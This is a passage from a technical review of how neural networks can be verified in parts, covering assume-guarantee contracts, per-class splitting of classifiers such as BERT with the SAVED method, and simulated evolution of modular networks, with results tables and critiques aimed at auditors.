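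Researchers have used assume-guarantee reasoning both to split a network into pieces and to fit a whole network into a larger system.

*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that verifies a neural network in parts. It builds on existing verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given region. These verifiers run out of memory on deep networks, so CoVeNN cuts the network into consecutive slices of layers and verifies them one at a time. The guarantee for each slice is a range for every number it passes on, and the verification of the next slice assumes those ranges.

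If the ranges are too wide, the proof fails even when the property is true, so CoVeNN tries to narrow them. In an example from the version submitted for review, the verifier first proves that two intermediate values stay within ±5 and ±10, which is too wide. Sampling suggests that they stay within about ±2 and ±4. CoVeNN then tries ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. If the verifier cannot prove those, CoVeNN uses what the verifier did establish to widen them to ±4 and ±7, which is narrow enough to complete the proof for the whole network.

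On seven networks with 20 properties each, the better version of CoVeNN proved 95 of the 140 properties. Without the narrowing step, CoVeNN proved 45. Two leading verifiers proved 14 and 11 on their own. The largest network had 110 layers and 706,000 parameters, and CoVeNN proved 13 of its 20 properties by cutting it into three parts. Across the seven networks, 42 properties could not be settled by any tool in the study.

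These properties are narrow. For the image classifiers, each property is that small changes to one particular image will not change the answer, so another image needs another proof. The contracts between slices are long lists of numerical ranges that a program found. An auditor can't learn from them what any slice does, but can still trust the conclusion. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters as the biggest network here.

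Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, keep the network N whole and prove things about the system around it. They write the system as W(S(N)), where S is the ordinary software and W the physical world. To prove a safety property Φ, they look for a contract ψ such that

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

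A neural-network verifier proves that the network f satisfies ψ, and a person proves the rest with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The second proof holds for every f that satisfies ψ, so a developer who installs a retrained network needs to repeat only the check of ψ.

The main example is a device that uses a network to choose drug doses. The contract requires the current concentration in the patient's blood, plus the peak concentration the new dose will add, to stay within a safe limit. The rest of the proof is an induction over doses. The device waits long enough between doses for the concentration to be falling when it gives the next one. The concentration from earlier doses therefore only declines, and the new dose adds at most its peak, so the total stays within the limit until the following dose. The same argument applies to each later dose, so the proof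 covers any number of them.

The network has five inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and one output. The proof assistant accepts the verifier's result without checking it. The model represents the patient's body as a single compartment. Daggitt and colleagues do not try to divide the network itself, which in their view "admits no semantically meaningful decomposition".

Vin and colleagues combine proof with testing. In their simulated emergency braking system, a car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning, and uses the median of the three readings. They assume that manufacturers guarantee the radar and laser for certain conditions, but the camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both within some error e of the true distance, so is the median, whatever the camera reports, because the median equals one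 of their readings or lies between them. The system can therefore meet its contract in those conditions even though nobody has audited the camera, its least predictable part.

The guaranteed conditions made up 35% of cases, so the researchers could spend all their simulation time on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could show at least a 94.59% probability that the car kept a safe distance, compared with 91.55% from testing the system as a whole. The method did better in 15 minutes than whole-system testing did in eight hours. In a second study, of a drone, the figures were 99.81% and 99.61%. Writing the braking proofs by hand took significant time, but an AI coding tool wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and a proof checker confirmed them. These probabilities apply to the simulator, and the researchers have not yet accounted for how it differs from the real world.

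None of these projects divided a trained network into parts that each had an intelligible job.

### Specifying the job

An auditor who argues that a system is safe because each part passes its tests has to defend several premises, starting with the premise that someone can specify what each part should do. But developers often train a network because they cannot write down the rule they want, as there is no formula for an honest or helpful answer, for example.

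One reply is that a contract need not describe a component's whole job. The contract for the dosing network defines which doses are too high, not which dose is best. An auditor can start from the property the system must have and work out the least that each part has to guarantee. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* applies this idea to AI agents. A calculation called the quotient takes the contracts for the system and its existing components and finds the most permissive requirement on the missing component that still makes the system contract hold.

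In the retina, for example, the left detector's output bit affects the answer only when the right half shows an object, so the bit only has to be correct on those images. But the detector receives no input from the right half, so in practice the bit has to be correct on every image.

This reply works only for properties that can be stated precisely, such as "the component never starts a payment without approval". For other properties, an auditor could use human judges or labelled examples, but the result is then an error rate, which depends on the test inputs.

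### Undeclared information

A contract covers only the information that the interface declares, but a number passed through the interface can carry much more. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, even if the contract defines it only as a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose the retina's left detector outputs 1 for seven of its eight objects and 1.001 for the eighth, and the combiner outputs 0 whenever an input is above 1.0005. An auditor who counts anything above 0.5 as a 1 finds all sixteen of the left detector's outputs correct. The combiner passes its four checks, which use inputs of exactly 0 and 1. All 36 checks succeed, but the network is wrong on the eight images that pair the left detector's eighth object with an object on the right.

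Rounding the signal to 0 or 1 removes the extra information, so the combiner can receive only four pairs of inputs, all of which the auditor has checked. The rounding has to happen in the running system, not only in the analysis. Watson and colleagues reduced TaxiNet's outputs to five positions and three headings for their analysis, which leaves 15 combinations. Their result would not automatically apply to an aircraft whose controller read the unrounded values.

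Rounding discards detail that later stages may need, and it makes training harder. Standard training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the output. A slight change before a rounding step usually has no effect, so developers need a workaround to train through it.

Even a rounded signal can carry a hidden message if the contract allows a choice of outputs. A detector whose contract fixes its output for every pattern has no freedom to encode anything else. A component that may choose among 1,024 equally acceptable wordings of a reply can encode 10 bits in its choice. Converting every reply to one standard wording would have the same effect as rounding but is much harder to do reliably.

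A component can also misinterpret a signal that carries the right information. If one component reports a distance in metres and another reads it as feet, both may still satisfy their own contracts. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes this general point and recommends verifying the interfaces and any translation between components, along with the contracts.

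### Properties that do not compose

The remaining premise is that the property still holds when the parts work together. The assume-guarantee rule applies to properties that an auditor can judge one run at a time, such as whether the output was correct. Confidentiality requires comparing runs, because it depends on whether an observer would have seen the same thing if the secret had been different.

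McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that some confidentiality properties do not compose. Two components can each have such a property while the system made by connecting them does not. These properties concern systems with secret and public users, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) give the example of ensuring that public users cannot work out which secret inputs have occurred.

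Suppose component A receives *s* secret messages from outside. A sends *a* secret messages to component B, and B sends *b* back. Each component decides at random whether to send an odd or even number. At the end, each publicly reports whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even.

| | Total | Example with s = 3, a = 2, b = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's report | s + a + b | 9, odd |
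| B's report | a + b | 6, even |

Neither report alone reveals anything about the secret messages the component received, because the component's own random messages make odd and even equally likely. But A's total exceeds B's by exactly s. The reports differ here, so anyone who sees both can tell that the number of secret messages was odd, which neither component reveals alone.

The leak depends on the loop between the components. If B sent its random messages elsewhere, A's total would no longer include them, and comparing the reports would reveal nothing about s. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that this kind of confidentiality, called non-interference, always composes when there is no feedback. They also showed how to connect components with feedback while preserving non-interference.

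Differential privacy, which limits what a published analysis can reveal about any one person, behaves better. An analysis has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. For two analyses with independent randomness, the probabilities multiply, so the factors do too:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂)

The losses therefore add up. Ten analyses with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 1, so one person's record can change the probability of any combination of results by a factor of at most about 2.7. The guarantee weakens as analyses accumulate, but an auditor can calculate in advance by how much.

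The practical reply to this objection is to choose a property that holds for the whole system if it holds for every component, or to state the property for the whole system and derive what each component must do. For example, if a password must stay secret, a rule that no component may reveal the complete password is not enough, because two components could each reveal half. A stricter rule, that no component may reveal anything that depends on the password, protects it even when the components work together.

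### What isolation does and what contracts add

This reasoning assumes that components affect each other only through their declared interfaces, which contracts cannot ensure. Rushby describes programs that share an aircraft's computer, where a faulty program might overwrite another's memory. A contract cannot stop a program that has failed from doing this, so something outside the programs has to. Engineers call this partitioning, and it is a form of causal isolation. In a neural network, the closest equivalent is the absence of any path of non-zero weights between two parts.

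Interfaces are easy to overlook, especially those that arise only when something breaks. The normal interfaces between Concorde and its tyres were mechanical and thermal, but engineers later learned that a disintegrating tyre could puncture the fuel tanks in the wings. In *Compositional Assurance*, Rushby adds that components can also interact through shared resources or through the physical system they control.

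Isolation does not establish whether a component is correct. A left detector with no connection to the right-hand pixels may still misclassify half its patterns. The contract specifies how to judge the detector, which inputs it must work on, and what other components may rely on.

Contracts can also cover failures, which matter in an audit. An ordinary contract allows a component to do anything if an input breaks the assumption, but Rushby argues that certification must also show that a system "cannot go badly wrong" when some of its parts fail. He gives each component a series of guarantees, from normal operation at level 0 to more limited guarantees at each level after that. If a component's internal faults are no worse than level i, and its neighbours still deliver their guarantees at level i or better, the component must also deliver its own guarantee at level i or better. This prevents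 one failure from causing a worse one elsewhere. For instance, a thrust reverser might normally use data from the engine controller but do something safe if the data stop arriving.

Certification authorities have been cautious about relying on contracts. In *Compositional Certification*, Rushby reported that no stringent certification regime he knew of endorsed the compositional approach. Authorities usually examined the whole system and the inside of every component, because components might interact unexpectedly. The US aviation regulator certified only complete aircraft, engines and propellers.

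Designers choose the boundaries of aircraft components. Before a contract can cover part of a trained network, someone has to find that part and then show that the rest of the network uses it only as the contract describes.

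## A trained classifier tested against a contract

Neural networks are trained without contracts for their inner parts, but a researcher can write one afterwards and test whether the network can meet it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The contract requires a classifier to split into one part per class. Together the parts must reproduce the original's decisions, and no two parts may be nearly identical.

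### One part per class

Software engineers have been splitting classifiers this way since 2020, mainly to reuse or repair the parts. Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, worked with small networks that recognise ten kinds of image, such as digits. To make a part for the digit 3, they ran images of 3s through the network and removed the connections of units that did not respond. The reduced network classified every image as a 3, so they restored the connections that mattered most for other digits and merged the nine other outputs into a single "not 3". To classify an image, they ran all ten parts and chose the one that gave a positive result. If several parts or none gave a positive result, they chose the part that gave its own class the highest probability.

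Across 16 networks, this reduced accuracy by 0.01% on average. But the parts shared many of their connections. Their average overlap, which is the number of connections two parts share divided by the number found in either, ranged from 0.40 to 0.75. One variant of the method reduced the overlap to 0.14 or less in 14 of the networks, but their accuracy was then at most 24%. In the other two networks, the overlap stayed near 0.5 and accuracy was 96% and 84%.

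Larger image classifiers were harder to split. In a follow-up, *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), accuracy fell by 1.77 percentage points on average, and one network dropped from 85.3% to 78.6%.

Other researchers changed the training to make the network easier to split. *Modularizing while Training* (2023) rewards a network for using the same weights on every example of a class and different weights for different classes. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), Ngo, Hassan and colleagues present MODA, which instead encourages similar activations within a class, different activations between classes, and few active units overall. They compared it with earlier methods, including GradSplitter, which *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) introduced for networks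 that are already trained. The comparison below uses VGG16, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 pictures of animals and vehicles. The last column is calculated from the two before it, to match Pan and Rajan's measure.

| Method | Accuracy of recombined parts | Average part, as share of network | Weights two parts share, as share of network | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MODA | 94.5% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 0.35 |
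| Modularizing while Training, without its usual retraining | 47.9% | 52.2% | 50.5% | 0.94 |
| GradSplitter | 94.7% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 0.89 |

The full network scored 95.2% on the same tasks. MODA's parts are tiny, but two of them still share about half their weights. Most of the sharing is in the early layers, which detect edges and textures that every class needs. The parts had more than 99% of the weights in common in the first three convolutional layers, compared with less than 0.15% in the last three. An auditor could study the shared layers once and the later layers class by class. MODA hardly split another network, ResNet18, on two harder image sets with 100 classes each. Each part contained at least 98% of the network.

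Lee and colleagues object that these projects judged their parts mainly by test accuracy. Two classifiers with the same test score can still disagree about many inputs outside the test set. They are most likely to disagree near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can change the label.

### The conditions

The contract has three conditions. Here Sₖ is the set of units in part k, and S is the set in the whole network.

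| Condition | Measure | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recombined parts agree with the original | Share of inputs near a decision boundary that get a different label | at most 10% |
| The parts differ from each other | Units in both Sᵢ and Sⱼ, divided by units in either | at most 0.5 for every pair |
| Each part is smaller than the whole | Size of Sₖ divided by size of S | at most 0.7 |

The contract needs its second and third conditions because fourteen copies of the original network would meet the first perfectly. Unlike an assume-guarantee contract, it has no separate guarantee for each part.

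Nobody can calculate how far an input is from the boundary of a large network, so Lee and colleagues use the margin instead:

m(x) = highest class score − second-highest class score

A small margin means the network nearly assigned another label. In this test, the 20% of inputs with the smallest margins count as near the boundary.

### How SAVED splits a network

The procedure, called SAVED, has four stages.

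1. Make one copy of the network for each class. Copy k produces two scores, one for class k and one for the strongest other class. The system as a whole picks the class whose own copy gives it the highest score. Every copy is still complete, so the system makes the same decisions as the original.

2. Find inputs close to the boundary. An algorithm alters an example until its label changes. It then takes the midpoint between the original and altered versions, keeps the half of the interval in which the label still changes, and repeats. Ten repetitions shrink the interval by a factor of 1,024.

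3. Learn a mask for each copy, which decides which units to keep. The weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a number for each unit that becomes either "keep" or "remove". To train through this rounding, the researchers ignore it when they calculate the adjustments. The loss penalises wrong answers on the examples from stage 2 and on ordinary ones, and it penalises keeping too many units. The target is to remove half.

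4. Recombine the parts and check the three conditions.

The masks remove whole neurons or channels. In some networks, removing a channel takes away an input that the next layer is built to receive, so the researchers also trim the neighbouring layers to fit.

### Which classifiers passed

Lee and colleagues tested a small version of the language model BERT on sorting texts into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and news stories into four (AG News). They also tested two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-34 and the transformer DeiT-small, on CIFAR-10.

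| Model and task | Classes | Disagreement near the boundary | Largest overlap | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | 14 | 0.052 | 0.363 | met |
| BERT, AG News | 4 | 0.2125 | 0.395 | not met |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.1 | below 0.5 | not met |
| DeiT-small, CIFAR-10 | 10 | above 0.1 | below 0.5 | not met |

For the image classifiers, the paper reports only whether each condition held. In both classifiers, masks over whole units produced distinct parts that disagreed too often with the original. Masks over individual weights could reduce the disagreement, but then the parts were almost identical.

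The researchers also tried ordinary pruning methods on DBPedia-14, removing half the network for each class. One, Wanda, selects weights to remove based on their size and the size of the activations they multiply. Another, MI pruning, ranks units by how much information their activations carry about the labels.

| Method | Disagreement | Largest overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAVED | 0.052 | 0.363 |
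| SAVED, with masks that start out favouring large weights | 0.127 | 0.922 |
| Wanda, removing individual weights | 0.0097 | 0.994 |
| Wanda, removing whole units | 0.380 | 0.989 |
| MI pruning, removing whole units | 0.349 | 0.867 |

Wanda's version for individual weights came closest to the original, with less than 1% disagreement, and would rank first on accuracy alone. It did so by keeping nearly the same half of the network for every class, so its 14 parts are effectively one smaller network.

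### How much a low overlap means

Parts of this size can have an overlap as low as 0.363 without being well separated. Two random halves of a network share a quarter of its units and together cover three quarters, so their overlap is 1/3. The most similar pair of parts on DBPedia-14 shared slightly more than that. On average, each unit belongs to seven of the 14 parts.

This fits the way SAVED trains its masks, since the published algorithm learns each one separately and its loss does not reward the parts for differing from one another. The low overlap could mean that different classes rely on different units, or that BERT has so much spare capacity that many different halves of it can recognise the same class, much as several clusters of GPT-2 could each produce the right answer alone.

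An auditor could distinguish these explanations by learning two masks for the same class from different samples of data. If those masks overlap no more than masks for different classes do, the low overlap between classes is not evidence that the parts specialise. The code and saved models are public, so this experiment would take little work.

### A part that fails inside a system that passes

The 10% limit applies to the combined answer of all 14 parts, and the individual parts vary widely. On DBPedia-14, the best part disagreed with the original on 1.7% of its boundary cases and the median part on 6.8%. The worst disagreed on 50.7%, which is about the rate expected from random guessing if the question is whether or not a text belongs to the class.

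The system can still be right because it ignores one of each part's two scores. Suppose the part for class 8 gives its own class a score of 4 and the strongest rival a score of 5. On its own, the part would reject class 8. But if none of the other 13 parts gives its own class more than 3, the system picks class 8. Lee and colleagues say that their contract covers the combined classifier and that some parts can compensate for the errors of others.

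For an auditor, this is the most serious weakness in the result. The assume-guarantee rule requires every component to meet its own guarantee, and the part for class 8 doesn't meet any useful one. An auditor relying on single parts would have to apply the 10% limit to each, and at least one would fail. Replacing a part would also be risky, because the other parts' scores may have been masking its errors or depending on its scores being low.

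Even a part that passed would only be faithful to the original network, which may be wrong. Suppose the original labels every text containing a certain phrase as a film. A faithful split preserves that fault and still satisfies the contract. If the phrase makes the network very confident, those texts will have large margins and the boundary test will leave them out.

### What the error bound covers

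Lee and colleagues add a correction for having tested only a sample of inputs. With n boundary cases and a 5% chance of being wrong, the true disagreement exceeds the measured one by at most

h = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

On DBPedia-14, h is 0.0115, which corresponds to about 14,000 cases. Adding it to 0.0521 gives 0.0636, comfortably under the limit.

This accounts for sampling error, but not for the difference between a small margin and a short distance to the boundary. Suppose one input has a margin of 2 in a region where the margin shrinks by 10 for each unit of distance, so the boundary is about 0.2 units away. Another input has a margin of only 1, but there the margin shrinks by 1 per unit, so the boundary is about 1 unit away, five times as far. The paper's theorem is that the measured figure is close to the disagreement within a set distance of the boundary, but its proof treats inputs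 with small margins and inputs near the boundary as the same group. The bound therefore holds only for inputs with small margins.

It also requires the parts to be fixed before anyone draws the test sample. In the published algorithm, the final check uses a dataset that was also used to learn the masks. An auditor should repeat the check on texts not used in training.

The paper also proves that if disagreement is at most ε near the boundary, and disagreements elsewhere make up at most δ of all inputs, then total disagreement is at most ε + δ. This bound is correct, but δ is an assumption. Removing half of a network could change its answers anywhere, including on inputs where the original was confident. An auditor can estimate δ by comparing the two versions on the other 80% of inputs.

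### Language models and image models

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers largely preserve their decision boundaries when split, whereas image models are hard to split. Their evidence for the claim about language transformers is one success and one failure, both with the same small model. The failure, on AG News, was by a wide margin. Each of the four parts disagreed with the original on between 18% and 31% of boundary cases, so a single difficult class did not cause the failure.

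The researchers suggest that with only four classes, each part has to cover a broader range of texts with half the units. They acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in subject, vocabulary and how fine the categories are. The comparison with images calls for the same caution, because the only task that passed has 14 classes and the other three have ten or fewer. The number of classes could explain the pattern equally well as the difference between text and images. Testing BERT on DBPedia-14 with some categories merged would help to separate the two explanations.

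Image models may still have separable parts despite these failures. SAVED's masks keep or remove whole units, so they would miss functions that occupy different subspaces of the same neurons. Saha and colleagues found such functions in several networks.

### Whether splitting makes verification cheaper

The paper's introduction says that splitting a network makes verification scale significantly better, but the paper reports no verification times, and its conclusion leaves the connection between splitting and verification to future work.

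Fourteen half-size parts contain seven times as many units as the original network. If the time to verify a network grows in proportion to its size raised to the power p, verifying all the parts takes 14/2ᵖ times as long as verifying the whole, which saves time only if p is greater than about 3.8. Verifiers that repeatedly divide a problem into smaller cases can take exponentially longer as networks grow, so verifying the parts could be faster, but someone would have to measure it.

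The parts also cannot be verified entirely separately. CoVeNN checked whether small changes to an input leave an image classifier's label the same. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that this property holds if the correct class's score stays above every other score. After the split, those scores come from 14 different parts. A verifier could calculate a range for each score and check that the correct class's lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other class. But the worst cases for different parts may occur on different inputs, so this check would sometimes fail even when the label never changes.

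A successful proof would apply to the recombined parts, which disagree with the original on about 5% of the boundary cases. To benefit from the proof, the developer would have to deploy the recombined version and run 14 half-size networks instead of one.

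## How modules arise in evolution

Living things have modules that nobody designed. Animals have separate organs for breathing and digestion, and much of a cell's chemistry runs in distinct pathways. Biologists disagree about why such modules evolved, and they have tested several explanations on small simulated networks, some of which solve the eight-pixel retina task. The explanations are hard to compare, partly because some researchers measured clusters of connections and others looked for sub-answers inside the network.

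To simulate evolution, a program generates a population of random networks and gives each one a fitness score based on how well it does a task. The program makes more copies of the fitter networks, sometimes with small random changes called mutations, and repeats the cycle for hundreds or thousands of generations.

This process rarely produces modules by itself. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) explain in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* that non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts out modular soon loses its modules, because so many mutations add a connection between modules that at least one of them almost always raises fitness.

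### Goals that vary in parts

In 2005, Kashtan and Alon changed the task while the networks evolved, using modularly varying goals, a sequence of goals that combine the same sub-problems in different ways.

In one experiment, a program evolved logic circuits built from NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. The first goal was (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z). The second goal replaced the AND with an OR, and the program switched between the two every 20 generations. Under the first goal alone, a typical circuit had 10 gates and no clear parts. Under alternating goals, a typical circuit had 11 gates in three modules, one for each XOR and one that combined their results.

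The other experiment evolved neural networks on the retina task, with the goal alternating between "left AND right" and "left OR right". The networks developed one module for each side of the image and a small final part that combined the two answers, so only the final part had to change when the goal did.

Kashtan and Alon measured structural modularity with a normalised Q score:

Q_m = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

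Q_rand is the average score of randomly rewired networks, and Q_max is the highest possible score for networks of that kind. The clusters in the wiring visibly matched the sub-problems.

In later simulations of logic circuits, populations with alternating goals also evolved faster, finding a perfect solution in fewer generations than populations with a fixed goal. The speed-up grew roughly as T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under the fixed goal, so a goal that takes ten times as long to reach has a speed-up about five times as large. Alternating between goals with no sub-problems in common usually hindered the search and produced no modules.

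### A model with an exact solution

Kashtan and colleagues reduced the idea to a model that they could solve exactly. A network turns a list of inputs v into a list of outputs by multiplying it by a matrix of weights A. Its fitness is

F = F₀ − |Av − u|² − ε Σ a_ij²

where F₀ is the highest possible benefit, u is the correct output, and the last term is a cost on the size of the weights. The number ε is small, so accuracy matters much more than economy.

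The smallest case has two inputs and two outputs. Goal 1 is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1), and goal 2 is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). A modular network passes each input straight to its own output, which gives the first output the weights (1, 0). This works for both goals, but it is not the cheapest solution to either:

| Weights into the first output | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Sum of squared weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
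| (½, ½) | met | not met | 0.5 |
| (½, −½) | not met | met | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | met | met | 1 |

Evolution settles on (½, ½) under goal 1 alone and on (½, −½) under goal 2 alone. Both solutions mix the inputs, because two small weights have a lower sum of squares than one large one. When the goals alternate, each moves the weights towards its own solutions, and the network ends up close to (1, 0), the only solution they share. The population faces only one goal at a time, but its weights still carry the effect of the previous goal.

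The model also accounts for the speed-up. Under goal 1, any two weights that add up to 1 give the correct first output. Once a network reaches such a pair, only the small cost term moves it towards the best pair, at a rate of 2ε. If the goals alternate so fast that evolution responds to their average, every error in the weights lowers fitness noticeably, and the slowest rate becomes 2(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, that is 101 times as fast.

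In this model, a modular matrix has zeros wherever an input and an output belong to different groups, so no path connects the groups. But evolution in the model may only come close to those zeros. If goal 1 applies three-quarters of the time and ε is 0.01, a stray weight of about 0.006 best fits the average of the two goals.

The modular solution is also easy to reach in this example because it is the only one that meets both goals exactly. In a network with hidden layers, many non-modular designs may meet both goals.

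### A failed replication

In 2022, McDougall, Bushnaq and Avery, who proposed the measure of influence in bits described earlier, tried to repeat the retina experiment. They found no modules in their networks under either fixed or alternating goals, even when they varied the mutation rate, the population size and the method of choosing parents.

McDougall and colleagues' replication used a simpler method of choosing parents than the original and changed some other details. They argued that these changes should not matter if modularly varying goals are as general a cause of modularity as the theory suggests, but they had begun work on a closer replication. They didn't repeat the experiment with logic circuits.

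Their explanation starts with what a network needs in order to switch goals. Suppose each detector in the retina network outputs 1 for an object and −1 otherwise. The final unit adds the two values and a constant b, and answers "yes" if the total is zero or more. With b = −1 it computes AND, and with b = 0 it computes OR, so a modular network can switch goals with one mutation. A tangled network may be able to do the same without separate detectors. It needs only a final total that is −1 when the image has one object, at least 0 when it has two and below −1 when it has none.

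If the same switch between goals happens hundreds of times, selection favours the networks that handle that switch best, whether or not they are modular. McDougall and colleagues therefore proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-problems, and never repeating one, so that a network could not tune itself to a particular switch. They had not yet run this test, and they acknowledged the simpler possibility that their program could not find modular solutions under any goals.

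A model of an evolutionary arms race makes the tuning explanation more plausible. Shin and MacCarthy (2015), in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, simulated parasites that benefit from resembling their hosts, as cuckoos do when their eggs match another bird's, and hosts that benefit from looking different. Each animal's appearance came from a network of ten genes that switch one another on and off. By about generation 100, both populations were alternating between one pattern of gene activity and its exact opposite.

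Usually a single mutation was enough to flip the whole pattern, and roughly 8% of mutations did so. The connections that could cause a flip were spread across the network, and new ones appeared whenever mutations used up the old ones. In Kashtan and Alon's work, by contrast, a fixed point in the network controlled the switch between modules. The arms race is not a case of modularly varying goals, because a complete reversal leaves no sub-problem unchanged. But it shows that populations can become good at a repeated switch without concentrating the change in one part.

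### Bacteria in changing habitats

If changing goals produce modules, species from changeable habitats should be more modular than species from stable ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this on 117 species of bacteria. They drew each species' metabolism as a network of chemicals connected by the reactions that turn one into another. They then ranked six types of habitat from the most constant (inside a host) to the most variable (soil).

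The normalised Q score rose with habitat variability (correlation 0.63). Species in variable habitats also have larger metabolic networks, so the researchers controlled for size in two ways. When they shrank every network to 60 chemicals, the correlation was 0.59. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24 but remained significant.

Parter and colleagues also checked functional modularity, meaning whether the chemicals in a cluster share a metabolic role. Clusters in species from variable habitats usually matched one role, such as making amino acids, while clusters in species from constant habitats tended to mix several.

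A comparison of two related bacteria suggests how modules disappear. *E. coli* moves between animal hosts and the outside world. It has one pathway for making the amino acid histidine and another for making purines, which are components of DNA. Both pathways produce the same intermediate chemical. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and has to supply its host with histidine constantly, so its purine pathway can take the intermediate from the histidine pathway. *Buchnera* needs fewer enzymes as a result, but its purine production now depends on its histidine production.

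Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis on 115 of the bacteria with a more complete database of reactions. The correlation between habitat and normalised Q disappeared:

| Database of reactions | Rank correlation | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier version | 0.31 | 0.0008 |
| Later version | −0.03 | 0.78 |

The earlier version still gave a positive correlation under Takemoto's slightly different procedure, so the change more likely came from the added data than from the method. The update enlarged the average network by 59% in chemicals and 69% in connections, but the growth differed among species. Bacteria in the most constant habitats tended to gain new pathways, which may form new clusters. Bacteria in variable habitats tended to gain connections between chemicals already in the database, which tend to blur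 existing clusters. Takemoto speculates that this is why the pattern vanished.

Takemoto does not rule out an effect of habitat, and calls for a better definition of variability. The six-point scale is crude, and the original sample included only three soil species. A habitat might also vary a lot without its demands splitting into recurring sub-problems. Even a strong correlation would not show that variable habitats cause modularity.

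Other evidence for the theory is less formal. *Evolution of Modularity*, a summary of a chapter from Alon's textbook on biological circuits, gives the example of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. The theory predicts that a ribosome will have few modules because its job hardly ever changes, and in fact most of its pieces have no obvious separate function.

*In Search of the Biological Significance of Modular Structures in Protein Networks* argues that clusters among interacting proteins may be a by-product of other evolutionary processes. It adds that cells do organise their functions in a modular way, but that this too might be a by-product. If clusters are a by-product, finding one would be no reason to expect it to have its own function.

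### A charge for every connection

The penalty in the solvable model favours mixing because it depends on the square of each weight. A fixed penalty for each connection disfavours mixing, even if the goal never changes, because the mixed solution (½, ½) uses two connections and (1, 0) uses one. Under goal 1 alone, however, (0, 1) incurs the same penalty as (1, 0), so penalising connections makes the network sparse but does not determine which input connects to which output.

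Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested whether selection for fewer and shorter connections could by itself produce modules on the retina task with a fixed goal, "left AND right". They evolved one set of populations for performance only and another for both performance and low connection cost. The program placed each network's units to keep the sum of the squared connection lengths small, and used that sum as the connection cost. Performance still had priority, because the program used connection cost in only 25% of its comparisons between networks.

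Each set had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per population. The researchers examined the best network from each run and tested adaptation separately on networks that had reached a perfect score.

| Result | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different clusters | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with single units that give the exact left and right answers | 0% | 39% |
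| Median share of images answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The first row, Q, measures only structure. The second records whether the best division of the wiring into two clusters also separates the two halves of the image. The third comes closest to measuring functional modularity because it records whether the network works out each sub-answer somewhere, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the unit that holds the answer.

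The third row is the most useful to an auditor, who can check a unit that gives the exact left answer against the known correct answers. But more than half of the runs with a connection cost had no pair of units that gave the exact answers for the two sides. In at least 17% of runs, the wiring separated the two sides but no pair of units gave both answers. When such a pair exists, the auditor still has to confirm that the rest of the network gets its information about each side only from those units.

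A network can also score well on these measures and still leak. The hand-wired retina described earlier had a Q of 0.41 even with one stray connection. The evolved networks have a different layout, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a median of 0.42 does not rule out a leak.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity, so selection for performance alone doesn't favour modular networks. But nearly all the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, so pressure to reduce connection costs moved populations towards modularity.

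Several variations gave similar results. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length also raised Q. Q also rose when the positions of the inputs were shuffled, which removed any advantage of having the left-hand pixels next to one another. Combining a connection penalty with alternating goals raised Q further. Giving each network a random number as its second score did not raise Q, so the penalty itself was responsible.

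The most important variation for an auditor used a task with no modular solution. The network had to report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole image. A connection cost still gave a higher Q than selection for performance alone, though not as high as on the ordinary retina task. The clusters in these networks could not correspond to independent sub-tasks, because the task had none. A rise in Q after adding a connection cost therefore does not show whether the network has divided up its work.

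### How much of Q is sparseness

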